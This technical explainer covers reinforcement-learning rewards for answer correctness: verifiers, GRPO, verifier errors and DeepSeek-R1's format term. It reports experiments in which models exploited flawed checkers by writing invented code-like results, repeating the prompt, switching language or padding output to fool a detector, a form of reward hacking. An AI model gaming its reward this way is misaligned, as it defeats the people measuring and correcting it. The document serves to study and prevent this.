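# Matching a reinforcement-learning reward to a benchmark's scoring rule: verifiers, format terms and proxy rewards for answer correctness

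## How a benchmark score becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks where a program can check the output. The model answers a question, the program (the verifier) compares the answer with a known one, and training makes accepted answers more likely. Mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks suit the method because each comes with an answer key or a set of tests.

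Researchers measure the resulting models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Training and benchmarks both need a program to check answers, but they often use different ones. The two programs may look for the answer in different places, accept different spellings of it, or treat a blank differently. The reward that training raises is then only a proxy for the benchmark score that people report.

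### One question through the scoring rule

Here is an invented question in the style of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems: "A bakery packs rolls in boxes of 12. It fills 7 boxes and has 5 rolls left over. How many rolls did it bake?" The answer key lists the number 89.

A scoring rule is the whole procedure that turns a model's outputs into a score, starting with the prompt. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on an openly documented family of language models, describes a typical rule for GSM8K. The prompt gives eight worked examples with their reasoning, followed by the question. The model generates its output by choosing the most likely token (a word or piece of a word) at each step. The answer extractor, a few lines of code, then takes the last number in the output. If the model writes "Seven boxes hold 84 rolls, and with the 5 left over that makes 89," the extractor takes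 89. This matches the answer key, so the question scores 1. The benchmark score is the average over all questions.

Each scoring step involves a choice. If the model had written "The bakery baked 89 rolls and filled 7 boxes", the same extractor would have taken the 7, and the question would have scored 0. The *Tulu 3* team had a similar problem on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Models often ignored the answer format shown in the examples, so the team wrote a "flex" extractor that looks for the answer in three different ways. Using three ways instead of one sometimes raised reported scores by up to 10 points without changing the models. The team also chose to average MATH scores within each section and then across sections, which gives a question in a small section more weight than one in a large section. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of such checkers, concludes that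 an accuracy figure depends on the verifier's configuration, which papers almost never report.

### The same question in training

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3*, which gave a model a reward of 10 for a correct output and 0 for any other. For GSM8K, it computed the reward the same way as the evaluation score, using the same eight-example prompt, taking the last number in the output and comparing it with the answer key. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, then made the approach popular by using one rule-based reward for the right answer and another for the right format to raise a model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

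DeepSeek's training method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts, first appeared in the company's earlier DeepSeekMath paper. The model in training, or policy, is a probability distribution over outputs. GRPO draws a group of outputs to one question from it (16 in DeepSeek's case), gives each a reward r_i, and computes for each an advantage:

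A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

The mean and standard deviation are computed from the rewards in the group. The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Clipping limits how far one step can move the policy, and a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, keeps the policy close to a reference model.

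In this example, the policy answers the bakery question eight times, with a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. Two outputs end in 89, the correct answer. Of the other six, some leave out the leftover rolls and end in 84, and some subtract them and end in 79. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right output gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The results for other groups of eight are as follows.

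| Right outputs in the group | Mean | Std | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | no signal |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | no signal | – |

A group whose rewards are all equal contributes nothing to learning. When nearly all the answers in a group are right, or nearly all are wrong, the few exceptions get large advantages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also notes this bias towards very easy and very hard questions. GRPO therefore weights questions differently from a plain average, even when the verifier is an exact copy of the benchmark's.

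The size of the reward, however, doesn't matter. The advantages in the table stay the same if a right answer gets 10, or if a right answer gets 3 and a wrong one gets 2. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any such rescaling. The policy learns from which outputs to a question get higher rewards than others, so a reward can match a scoring rule without sharing its units.

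Even when a reward carefully copies a benchmark's scoring rule, training and evaluation can differ in other ways. GSM8K uses different questions for training and testing. GRPO samples varied outputs, while the evaluation in *Tulu 3* uses a single output from greedy decoding. For MATH, *Tulu 3* includes three worked examples in the training prompt and four in the evaluation prompt. These differences are small compared with a difference in the verifier itself.

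### When the verifier errs

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. The last-number extractor can produce both on the bakery question. It extracts 7 from "The bakery baked 89 rolls and filled 7 boxes", which is a false negative, and 89 from "It baked 84 rolls, and 5 more would have made 89", which is a false positive.

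A single false negative can reverse the training signal for a correct output. If the verifier wrongly rejects one of the two right answers in the earlier group, the mean reward drops to 0.125. The accepted answer then gets an advantage of +2.65 and the rejected one gets −0.38, so training makes a correct solution less likely, along with the six wrong ones.

Over many groups, though, errors of a certain kind merely weaken the signal. Suppose the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, whatever else those answers contain, and suppose the policy is right a quarter of the time. A right output now earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1, and the average over all outputs is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275. Right outputs stand 0.525 above that average, where a perfect verifier would put them 0.75 above. Wrong ones stand 0.175 below it instead of 0.25. Both distances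 have shrunk to 70% of their former size, and 0.7 is what one gets from

J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate) = 1 − 0.1 − 0.2.

This is because every output, right or wrong, receives at least the false-positive rate on average, and subtracting the mean removes that common amount, leaving the difference between the 0.8 and the 0.1. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, point out that the factor is exact only for advantages that only subtract the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation, which the errors also change, adds a further factor. In the example, the standard deviation rises from 0.433 to 0.447, so the gap between right and wrong shrinks to about 68% rather than 70%.

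In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) based a theory of training on this factor, J. In their model, the share of wrong outputs shrinks when J is positive, drifts when J is zero, and grows until wrong outputs take over when J is negative. They argue that as long as J stays positive, errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. Their experiments, which trained a small model to write Python under artificial errors, showed the change in behavior at J = 0.

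The claim about the end point is weaker than the one about direction. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that, under a KL penalty, the policy settles at a strictly lower accuracy when the rewards contain errors. Intuitively, the errors weaken the pull towards right answers, while the penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model as strongly as before. A finite run may also end before the policy catches up, and equal values of J do not guarantee equal results. Gupta and Joshi report that Rad and colleagues' runs at J = 0.3 ended at 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and at 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

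All of this also assumes, as Cai and colleagues state explicitly, that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. The last-number extractor violates this assumption because it misjudges every correct output that mentions the boxes last, but no correct output that ends with the total. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call such errors systematic, as opposed to random. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, which it cannot do with random ones.

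### The argument for matching

Training raises the expected reward, but the update doesn't use the benchmark's score, so the score may not rise too. A rise in expected reward guarantees a rise in expected score only if, for any two policies, the one with the higher expected reward also has the higher expected score. Skalse and colleagues named the failure of this condition in 2022, calling a proxy reward hackable if moving from some policy to another raises the proxy but lowers the true return.

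A hackable reward may do no damage in a given run, since training may never pass through such a pair. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when it does, for a verifier that accepts every correct output and some wrong ones. A rising acceptance rate adds correct outputs, while a rising share of errors among accepted outputs removes some. Correctness falls whenever the second effect is larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the verifier accepts 50% of outputs early in training and 60% later, while the share of accepted outputs that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%. Average reward rises by ten points, but the share of all outputs that are correct falls from 0.50 × 0.90 = 45% to 0.60 × 0.70 = 42%.

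Moya and colleagues prove that the complete record of a training run, including every prompt, output and verdict, has the same distribution whether all the accepted outputs are correct or some are wrong. To tell the two cases apart, someone therefore has to check a sample of accepted outputs by other means. If the goal is the benchmark score, copying the benchmark's verifier is an easy way to avoid this problem, because the reward then can't accept an output that the benchmark would reject.

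The mismatch can occur even when no wrong answer passes. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time when it answers in free text, but only 50% of the time when it puts its final answer in a box, the usual LaTeX convention for marking a result. Perhaps it saw fewer worked solutions with boxed answers. One extractor reads only boxes, and another reads both formats.

| Habit | Actually right | Average reward, boxes only | Average reward, boxes and text |
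| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free text | 60% | 0 | 0.6 |
| Box | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If b is the share of outputs with a box, the average reward is 0.5b under the box-only extractor and 0.6 − 0.1b under the extractor that reads both boxed and unboxed answers. The first rises with b and the second falls, so training against either extractor moves the model away from the best score under the other. A model that learns to box everything loses only 10 points on a benchmark that reads both, but one that learns to box nothing scores zero on a benchmark that reads only boxes.

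The factor J does not reveal the problem here. When half the outputs use a box, 55% of all outputs are right, but the box-only extractor rejects the 30% of outputs that are right in free text. Its false-negative rate is 30/55, or about 55%, and its false-positive rate is zero, so J is about 0.45. According to the theory for random errors, right answers should still become more common, only more slowly. Instead, their share falls from 55% to 50% as more outputs use boxes.

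The example holds accuracy fixed within each habit. A real model would also get better at solving problems when it boxes its answers, and the ten-point gap might close. There is some evidence that such gaps are often small. Egashira and colleagues trained models on sums of decimal numbers with a verifier that rejected correct answers containing a certain LaTeX mark. The models first dropped the mark and then improved almost as they would have with a correct verifier, presumably because the mark hadn't helped them get the sums right. Rejecting a form does lasting harm only if the model reasons better when using it.

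### Reasons to depart from the benchmark's rule

An exact copy of a right-or-wrong scoring rule may be a poor training reward. If all eight outputs in a group fail, the policy learns nothing from them, even if one was nearly correct, and in the analysis by Rad and colleagues, a policy that never succeeds at a question never starts to. Partial credit would help. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained on short programming problems with three tests each and used the fraction of tests passed as the reward, so a group with no working program could still produce a ranking. But partial credit can also rank policies in the wrong order. A policy that passes two of three tests on every problem gets an average reward of 0.67, while one that passes all three on half the problems and none on the rest gets 0.5. On a benchmark that requires all three tests,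 the first policy scores zero and the second 50%. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) calls program-verifiable partial credit the defining open gap for practitioners.

Training may tolerate some verifier errors, in which case the reward need not match the benchmark's scoring rule exactly. Plesner and colleagues tested this on the same programming problems by inverting all the test results in randomly chosen groups. With up to 20% of groups inverted, their main model, Qwen3 8B, ended within one percentage point of clean training, and at 30% it lost about two. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, on only 90 validation problems, so a loss of two or three points can't be ruled out. Inverting a whole group is also a mild kind of error, because it flips the sign of every advantage in the group, and the average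 advantage still points the right way as long as this happens less than half the time. When the team instead inverted 10% of individual outputs, the best validation reward fell from 0.900 to 0.864, though the lower figure comes from only two runs.

Verifier errors that a policy can learn to trigger can do more harm than errors that look random to it. In their arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept any output that contained a chosen keyword. With "Certainly" as the keyword, the model began with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but training stalled because nearly every output earned full reward. With "python", the model began to write code-like text followed by invented results. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", against 85.6% for clean training. The initial error rate did not predict which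 outcome would occur. There is decent evidence that training tolerates a mismatch between the reward and the benchmark when it looks random to the policy, but most differences between two answer extractors do not look random.

It is also unclear whether a reward should match the benchmark at all. People want a model that can do arithmetic, and its GSM8K score is one estimate of that ability. Gupta and Joshi point out that correctness is itself a choice of target. If the aim is valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive, but the benchmark's rule accepts it. Pursuing one score can also hurt performance elsewhere. The *Tulu 3* team used a GSM8K reward that closely followed the evaluation, and their released 8-billion-parameter model scored 87.6% on GSM8K, up from 84.3% before RLVR. Some training runs reached as high as 89.4%, but the team didn't choose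 those models because they tended to do worse on other benchmarks. An exact match also copies the benchmark's quirks. Under the last-number rule, for example, a model learns never to write another number after the total, which has nothing to do with arithmetic.

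## Checking mathematical answers by rules

The last-number rule works for GSM8K because every answer is a plain number. Competition problems also have fractions, roots, intervals and formulas as answers, and a model can write most of these in several correct ways. A rule-based verifier for such problems has to find the answer in the output, remove anything that doesn't affect its value, and decide whether the rest equals the reference answer.

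### From output to verdict

Math-Verify, an open-source Python library from Hugging Face, is commonly used to check mathematical answers. According to its documentation, it extracts the answer, converts it to a common representation, and compares it with the answer key.

The extraction step searches the output for text patterns in order of priority, typically the last box, then phrases such as "the answer is", then the last number or formula. Users choose whether the library looks for LaTeX, plain expressions such as 1/2, or both. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier*, part of a framework for AI agents, turns on both.

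Next, the verifier removes parts that don't change the answer, such as dollar signs, bracket-sizing commands, and units. These rules change over time. For example, according to Hugging Face's *Releases*, the library's version history, version 0.8.0 changed how the library handles boxes with units or percentages and outputs with several boxes.

SymPy, a Python library for algebra, then converts the cleaned text into a mathematical object. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* page gives the example of the key {1,3} ∪ {2,4} and the answer {1,2,3,4}. The two strings differ, but SymPy can compute the union and check that the sets are equal.

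Many verifiers compare the answer with the key through a series of tests, in order of increasing computation. They first compare the two as strings. If the strings differ, they compute both as decimal numbers and accept a small difference. If that fails, or if the answer contains variables, they use SymPy to simplify the difference between the two expressions and accept the answer if the result is zero. This test can show that x(x + 2) and x² + 2x are equal.

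Here is what such a cascade does with three answers when the key is `\frac{1}{2}`, the LaTeX form of one half.

| Answer | As strings | As numbers | As algebra | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | equal, once cleaning has rewritten the LaTeX fraction | – | – | accepted |
| 0.5 | different | both are 0.5 | – | accepted |
| 0.5. | different | Python can't read "0.5." as a number | SymPy reports a syntax error | none |

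The third answer fails only because of its final period, so a cleaning step that removes final periods would make the third row the same as the second. A period after the box, as in `\boxed{0.5}.`, is harmless because the extractor takes only what is inside the box. The period causes trouble when the model puts it inside the box, or when the extractor takes the end of a sentence from free text. Training code has to turn a missing verdict into some reward, usually 0, so the policy gets the same reward as for a wrong answer. A verifier that compares only strings would stop after the first test and reject 0.5 as well.

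### An audit with rewritten answers

In September 2026, the independent researcher Esther Xin published *Where the Verifier Fails*, which measures how often such steps go wrong. Normally, someone has to judge whether a rejected answer was correct. Xin avoided this by rewriting an answer key in ways that cannot change its meaning, such as adding a space or replacing LaTeX's normal fraction command with the one for large fractions. If a verifier marks the key and its rewrite as different, this is a false negative by construction. Likewise, if it accepts a rewrite that does change the meaning, such as adding 1 to a number, this is a false positive.

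Xin used 4,990 answer keys. Most came from GSM8K, MATH and Big-Math, a large collection of mathematics problems, but 2,000 were synthetic because real keys rarely contain sets or intervals. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to the keys and ran four verifiers on the results, which gave 307,420 verdicts. The verifiers were Math-Verify in its default LaTeX setting, Math-Verify restricted to plain expressions, a string normalizer from the DeepSeekMath project, and a cascade like the one above. Xin scored each verifier only on the kinds of answer it is supposed to handle.

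The string normalizer accepted 95.2% of correct rewrites, the highest share of any verifier, and Math-Verify with plain expressions accepted 53.8%, the lowest. Math-Verify's LaTeX and plain-expression settings disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in the LaTeX setting and 74.1% in the plain one. Both settings rejected `\frac{1}{2}` with a period after it.

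However, those shares depend on the mix of rewrites. Whitespace and punctuation rewrites made up about half of the test (15,704 of the 31,266 pairs for the default setting), and they can be separated from the rest using the audit's counts.

| Verifier | All rewrites accepted | Whitespace and punctuation | All others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| String normalizer | 95.2% | 95.6% | 94.7% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 95.6% | 79.0% |
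| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 62.8% | 97.2% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 50.0% | 62.0% |

In the last column, Math-Verify's default setting moves from third place to first. The string normalizer's 94.7% excludes sets and unreduced fractions, which it isn't meant to handle. It rejected every one of them, and counting them would lower its figure to about 78%. Math-Verify's default setting handles the mathematics well but often fails on spaces and periods, so a few lines of code that trim the answer first would probably remove most of its failures.

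The cascade's failures were all cases in which it crashed or returned no verdict. Whenever it did judge a correct rewrite, it accepted it. Its false positives came from the numerical comparison, which accepts an answer if

|answer − key| / |key| ≤ 0.0001.

For an answer that is off by one, the left side is 1 / |key|. With a key of 9,999, this is about 0.00010001, just above the limit, so the cascade rejects the answer. With a key of 10,000, it is exactly 0.0001, so 10,001 passes. In Xin's results, the cascade accepted none of the 1,081 off-by-one answers to keys below 10,000 and all 206 to keys of 10,000 or more. The other three verifiers accepted none. AIME answers never exceed 999, so the cascade's error can't affect them, but counting problems with large answers are prone to off-by-one mistakes.

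A tolerance is useful because models round their answers, and so do the people who write keys. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) collects correct answers that a rule-based verifier rejected. One is 85.71 for the key 600/7. Its relative error is about 0.00005, so Xin's cascade would accept it. Another is 84/13 days for the key 6.46 days. The answer is exact and the key is rounded, but the relative error is about 0.00024, so the cascade would reject the answer. A tolerance of 0.0001 is therefore too strict for some keys and too loose for others. Requiring exact equality whenever the key is a whole number would solve the off-by-one problem, but not the problem of rounded keys.

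Xin didn't train any models or use real model outputs. Models put periods and line breaks after their answers much less often than the test did, so the acceptance rates show where a verifier can fail but are a poor guide to how often it will.

### Which errors training can survive

Arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues show the effect on training. The models had to add and subtract three to six numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program can always compute the right answer, the team could reward a model using a deliberately faulty verifier and track the model's true accuracy separately. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using 64 new questions per step and four outputs per question. The table gives the percentage of correct outputs on 500 fresh questions after training.

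| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of the right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers that contain a certain LaTeX mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects right answers that lack this mark | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the key | 69.2 | 54.3 |

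Before training, the models scored 20.6 and 16.2, so both improved a lot even with the damaged verifiers. No form of false negative did Qwen much harm. Egashira and colleagues describe the effect of false negatives as a delay, with the model reaching a similar level later. That description understates the harm to OLMo, which ended 13.5 points lower when the verifier rejected right answers at random and about 9 points lower when it had to use the LaTeX mark. OLMo might have caught up with more training, but a team with a budget for 500 steps would have had a worse model.

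In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen eventually began to answer in Chinese, while OLMo began to add repetitive English words that confused the language detector. These workarounds restored much of the models' accuracy but made their outputs undesirable. A false negative that the policy can avoid may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly and still change how the model writes.

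The tolerance in the last row was much more harmful. By about step 50, the verifier accepted nearly every output, and learning stalled. Results got worse, especially for OLMo, when the team halved the accepted range to only values above the key or only values below it. The narrower range accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but it apparently taught the model to guess too high or too low.

The team also tried a relative tolerance of 0.0001, the same as in Xin's cascade, on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model that already follows instructions. The model's accuracy stayed flat during training, and it collapsed with larger tolerances. On these sums, a tolerance of 0.0001 accepts 79.64 when the correct answer is 79.637, and a model that can nearly add decimals produces many near misses like this. Most wrong answers to competition problems are further off, so the same tolerance probably does less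 harm there. It would still be risky on a dataset with many long decimals.

Egashira and colleagues found two measurements that help predict the outcome of training when a verifier's errors depend on a phrase in the output. One is how often the phrase occurs before training. The other, the conditional advantage, is the average advantage of outputs containing the phrase when a correct verifier computes the rewards. It is positive if those outputs are right more often than other outputs for the same question. In about 60 runs, the verifier accepted any output with a particular three-word phrase. "To the result" occurred in 12.1% of outputs and had a conditional advantage of +0.27, because the model wrote it while adding numbers correctly. Accuracy levelled off at 68% in training with this phrase. "Reason step by" was about as common, at 12.8%, but had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The model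 learned to repeat the prompt instead of solving the problem, and accuracy fell to 2%. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage, −0.14, but occurred in only 5.9% of outputs. The model never learned to exploit it and reached 89% accuracy.

Occasional use of a correct but resource-intensive verifier can help. Replacing the damaged verifier with the correct one on every tenth step mostly fixed the runs that had levelled off, but the runs that collapsed needed the correct one on every second step.

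### Repairing false negatives

Rule-based verifiers for mathematics mostly fail by rejecting right answers. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements by Huang and colleagues in which such verifiers accepted 86% to 93% of right answers on average, and at least 99% of the answers they accepted were right. These false negatives mix the kinds that Egashira and colleagues tested separately. A model can learn to avoid some, such as those caused by a forbidden LaTeX mark, but not those caused by an oddly written answer key.

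Xu and colleagues studied where these errors come from. They had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer each problem in Big-Math four times, and kept the 226,000 boxed answers that Prime Verifier, a common rule-based checker, had marked wrong. Two language models then rechecked these answers and both judged 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, to be right. A manual check of 200 found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, not of all responses as the paper's abstract says. Big-Math has more than 250,000 problems, so with four answers each, the 87,000 are less than 9% of all outputs. Unless many outputs lacked a box, the checker rejected roughly one right answer in ten, which is consistent with the range from Huang and colleagues.

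The most common cause was ordinary language in the key or in the answer. For one problem, the key was "Any odd number of participants" and the model answered "odd". Formatting was second, and differences in notation, such as k < −5 for the interval (−∞, −5), were third. Better parsing can fix the interval example, but it's hard to write a rule that accepts "odd" for "Any odd number of participants".

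The false negatives did the most harm early in training. In GRPO runs with eight outputs per question, Prime Verifier initially found no correct answer for 50% of the questions, while language models checking the outputs found none for only 35%. The policy therefore learned nothing from about 15% of the questions, even though it had answered them correctly at least once. These errors also tend to affect whole groups, because all eight outputs are checked against the same awkward reference answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between verifier failures within a group, but note that shared difficulty may explain part of it.

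Xu and colleagues propose TinyV, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 159,000 examples to recognize right answers that the rules have rejected. TinyV checks only the outputs that the rules reject, and it adds about 6% to the computation needed for training. The team trained each of two models on 5,000 questions, both with and without TinyV, and compared their accuracy.

| Benchmark | Graded by | Qwen2.5-7B, rules | with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules | with TinyV |
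| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HardVerify-Math | language model | 58.6 | 68.7 | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH | rules | 72.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| AMC | rules | 44.6 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| OlympiadBench | rules | 31.7 | 32.4 | 38.0 | 37.0 |

The large gain is on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that the team chose because Prime Verifier rejects correct answers to them. On the three benchmarks that Prime Verifier itself graded, the average rose by only 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. The second model's gain came mostly from AMC, where it improved by nearly five points, or four questions. The training questions also favored TinyV, because the team selected ones with known false negatives.

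The gain on HardVerify-Math probably reflects some real learning, since the language model that graded the answers should accept both models' ways of writing them. But TinyV also learned its judgments from language models, so it and the grader may accept some of the same wrong answers. Repairing the reward made little difference to scores on benchmarks that use strict rules, which is disappointing for a team whose benchmark is scored that way. The figures don't show whether the models solved hardly any more of those problems or solved more but wrote some answers in forms that the rules reject.

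### Correcting the update

It is also possible to leave the verifier as it is and change the way that training uses its verdicts. Cai and colleagues assume that the false-positive rate ρ₀ and the false-negative rate ρ₁ are known and constant. Their backward correction replaces each reward r with

(r − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

With the bakery example's error rates of 10% and 20%, an accepted output now gets 0.9 / 0.7 ≈ 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.1 / 0.7 ≈ −0.14. The verifier accepts 80% of right outputs, so these receive 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 1 on average. It accepts 10% of wrong outputs, so these receive 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 ≈ 0 on average, and both averages match the rewards a perfect verifier would give.

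The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, ρ₁. It multiplies the update for an accepted output by ρ₁ and the update for a rejected one by ρ₁ − 1. In the example, these multipliers are 0.2 and −0.8. The average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for right outputs and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for wrong ones. The policy learns by making wrong outputs less likely, and the probability they lose goes to the right ones. The forward version also avoids the backward version's division by 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁, which is unstable when the verifier is poor.

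GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel the backward correction, as it cancels any rescaling of the rewards, so Cai and colleagues put the corrected values straight into the update and skip the normalization within each group. If the error rates are constant, the errors only weaken the signal, which is why Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the different normalization rather than from knowing the error rates, which makes Cai and colleagues' results harder to interpret. In line with this, the forward correction worked about equally well when they gave it false-negative rates from 0.1 to 0.3, where the true rate was 0.2.

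To test the method on a real verifier, the team used TinyV to estimate the false-negative rate during training. For example, if the rules accept 600 outputs and reject 400, and TinyV rechecks a random 40 of the rejected ones and finds 6 correct, this suggests about 60 false negatives among the 400. The estimated rate is then 60 / (600 + 60), or about 9%. The table shows the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

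| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Rules | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Rules, with TinyV rechecking rejections | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| Rules, with forward correction | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than the plain rules on every model. Rechecking rejected answers with TinyV lowered the average for three of the four models. Different training questions may explain why this seems to contradict Xu and colleagues. Cai and colleagues used DeepScaleR, which Xu and colleagues describe as having easily verifiable answers. With few false negatives to fix, TinyV's own mistakes may have outweighed its benefit.

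Cai and colleagues also tested artificial errors that broke their assumption of constant error rates. The verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on features such as a decimal or a missing box. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the uncorrected rewards lowered its average from 20.3 to 17.6, while the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2 and 31.9. The drop is surprising because 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ was 0.35 even for the disfavored formats, so the theory for random errors would predict slow improvement. The corrected runs did about as well as training with the real rules. The corrections are therefore worth trying, although it isn't clear why they work so well.

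### Choosing a checker for training

A team that uses the benchmark's own checker as the reward avoids the mismatches described earlier but inherits the checker's false negatives. The experiments with arithmetic suggest that these do little harm when the model can avoid them by writing its answers differently, though OLMo's results indicate that even this takes time. They do more harm when the answer key itself is the problem, because the model can't learn to guess that the expected answer is "Any odd number of participants".

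A more lenient checker recovers some of those questions but may reward forms that the benchmark rejects. Xin's string normalizer, for example, rejected 25.4% of the rewrites that turned a fraction into a decimal or the reverse. A model that learned to write decimals under a lenient reward could lose a good part of those answers on a benchmark with that normalizer. The models trained with TinyV did not score worse overall on benchmarks with strict rules, so there is no direct evidence of serious harm. But the potential loss is large. *Tulu 3* reports that answer extraction alone can change MATH scores by up to 10 points, well above the roughly two points that the forward correction gained. Some published gains from training may also come from the extractor.

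Copying a checker takes some care, because a model trained with ModelScope's checker and tested with OpenCompass' is scored by two different sets of rules, even though both are standard tools. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils*, part of a reinforcement-learning framework, adapts the official evaluation code for Qwen2.5-Math but keeps only the parsing for one prompt format. OpenCompass' *math verify* page describes an evaluator that builds on Math-Verify and uses LaTeX extraction for both the answer and the key.

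In the earlier example with boxed answers, training on the stricter rule did far less harm than training on the more lenient one, so the stricter rule is the safer choice when the reward can't match the benchmark's rule exactly. A lenient checker is still useful for finding the questions on which the strict one fails. The team can then rewrite those keys, for instance by replacing 6.46 with 84/13, or leave the questions out. Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with Prime Verifier on 5,000 easily verifiable questions from DeepScaleR. The model scored 72.6% on MATH and 53.0% on HardVerify-Math, compared with 72.4% and 58.6% after training on the awkward questions with the same checker. The two datasets differ in other ways too, but leaving out the awkward questions seems to sacrifice little accuracy on a benchmark with simple keys.

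## The format term in DeepSeek-R1 and its successors

A checker that reads only boxed answers already trains a model to box its answers, as the earlier example showed. Many teams also reward the format directly, through a separate part of the reward called a format term. The best-known example is in *DeepSeek-R1*. Later projects have copied, changed or dropped this term.

### DeepSeek's three rewards

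DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. R1 first learned from thousands of example solutions and then went through several further stages of training. R1-Zero's reward was the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally.

The accuracy part checks the answer. For a mathematics problem, the model must give its final answer in a specified form, such as a box, so that a rule-based verifier can find it reliably. For a programming problem, a compiler runs the code against a set of tests. DeepSeek chose not to use neural networks as judges for reasoning tasks because the team had observed that models learn to exploit such judges in large training runs, and because retraining the judges takes a lot of computing power.

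DeepSeek prompts the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The model receives the format reward for putting the tags around its reasoning. DeepSeek wanted a clear boundary around the reasoning to make outputs easier to interpret and analyze, and did not list higher accuracy as a reason.

R1-Zero's reward depended on format in two ways. A correct answer outside the required box could receive no accuracy reward, and the required tags were rewarded whether or not the answer was correct. The scorer for a mathematics benchmark has to locate the answer but does not use the tags. If each part of the reward is 0 or 1, a wrong answer with the tags gets the same total as a correct boxed answer without them.

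R1-Zero also tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. In a test on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, this reward kept the language consistent, whereas mixing increased during training without it. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, but coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted this loss because people prefer reasoning they can read.

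### Four ways to build the term

Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let f be 1 if the output has the required form and 0 if it doesn't. Adding a format term with weight w makes the reward c + w·f. DeepSeek weights the two terms equally, so w = 1. Multiplying the terms instead makes the reward c·f, which is 1 only if the answer is right and the output has the required form.

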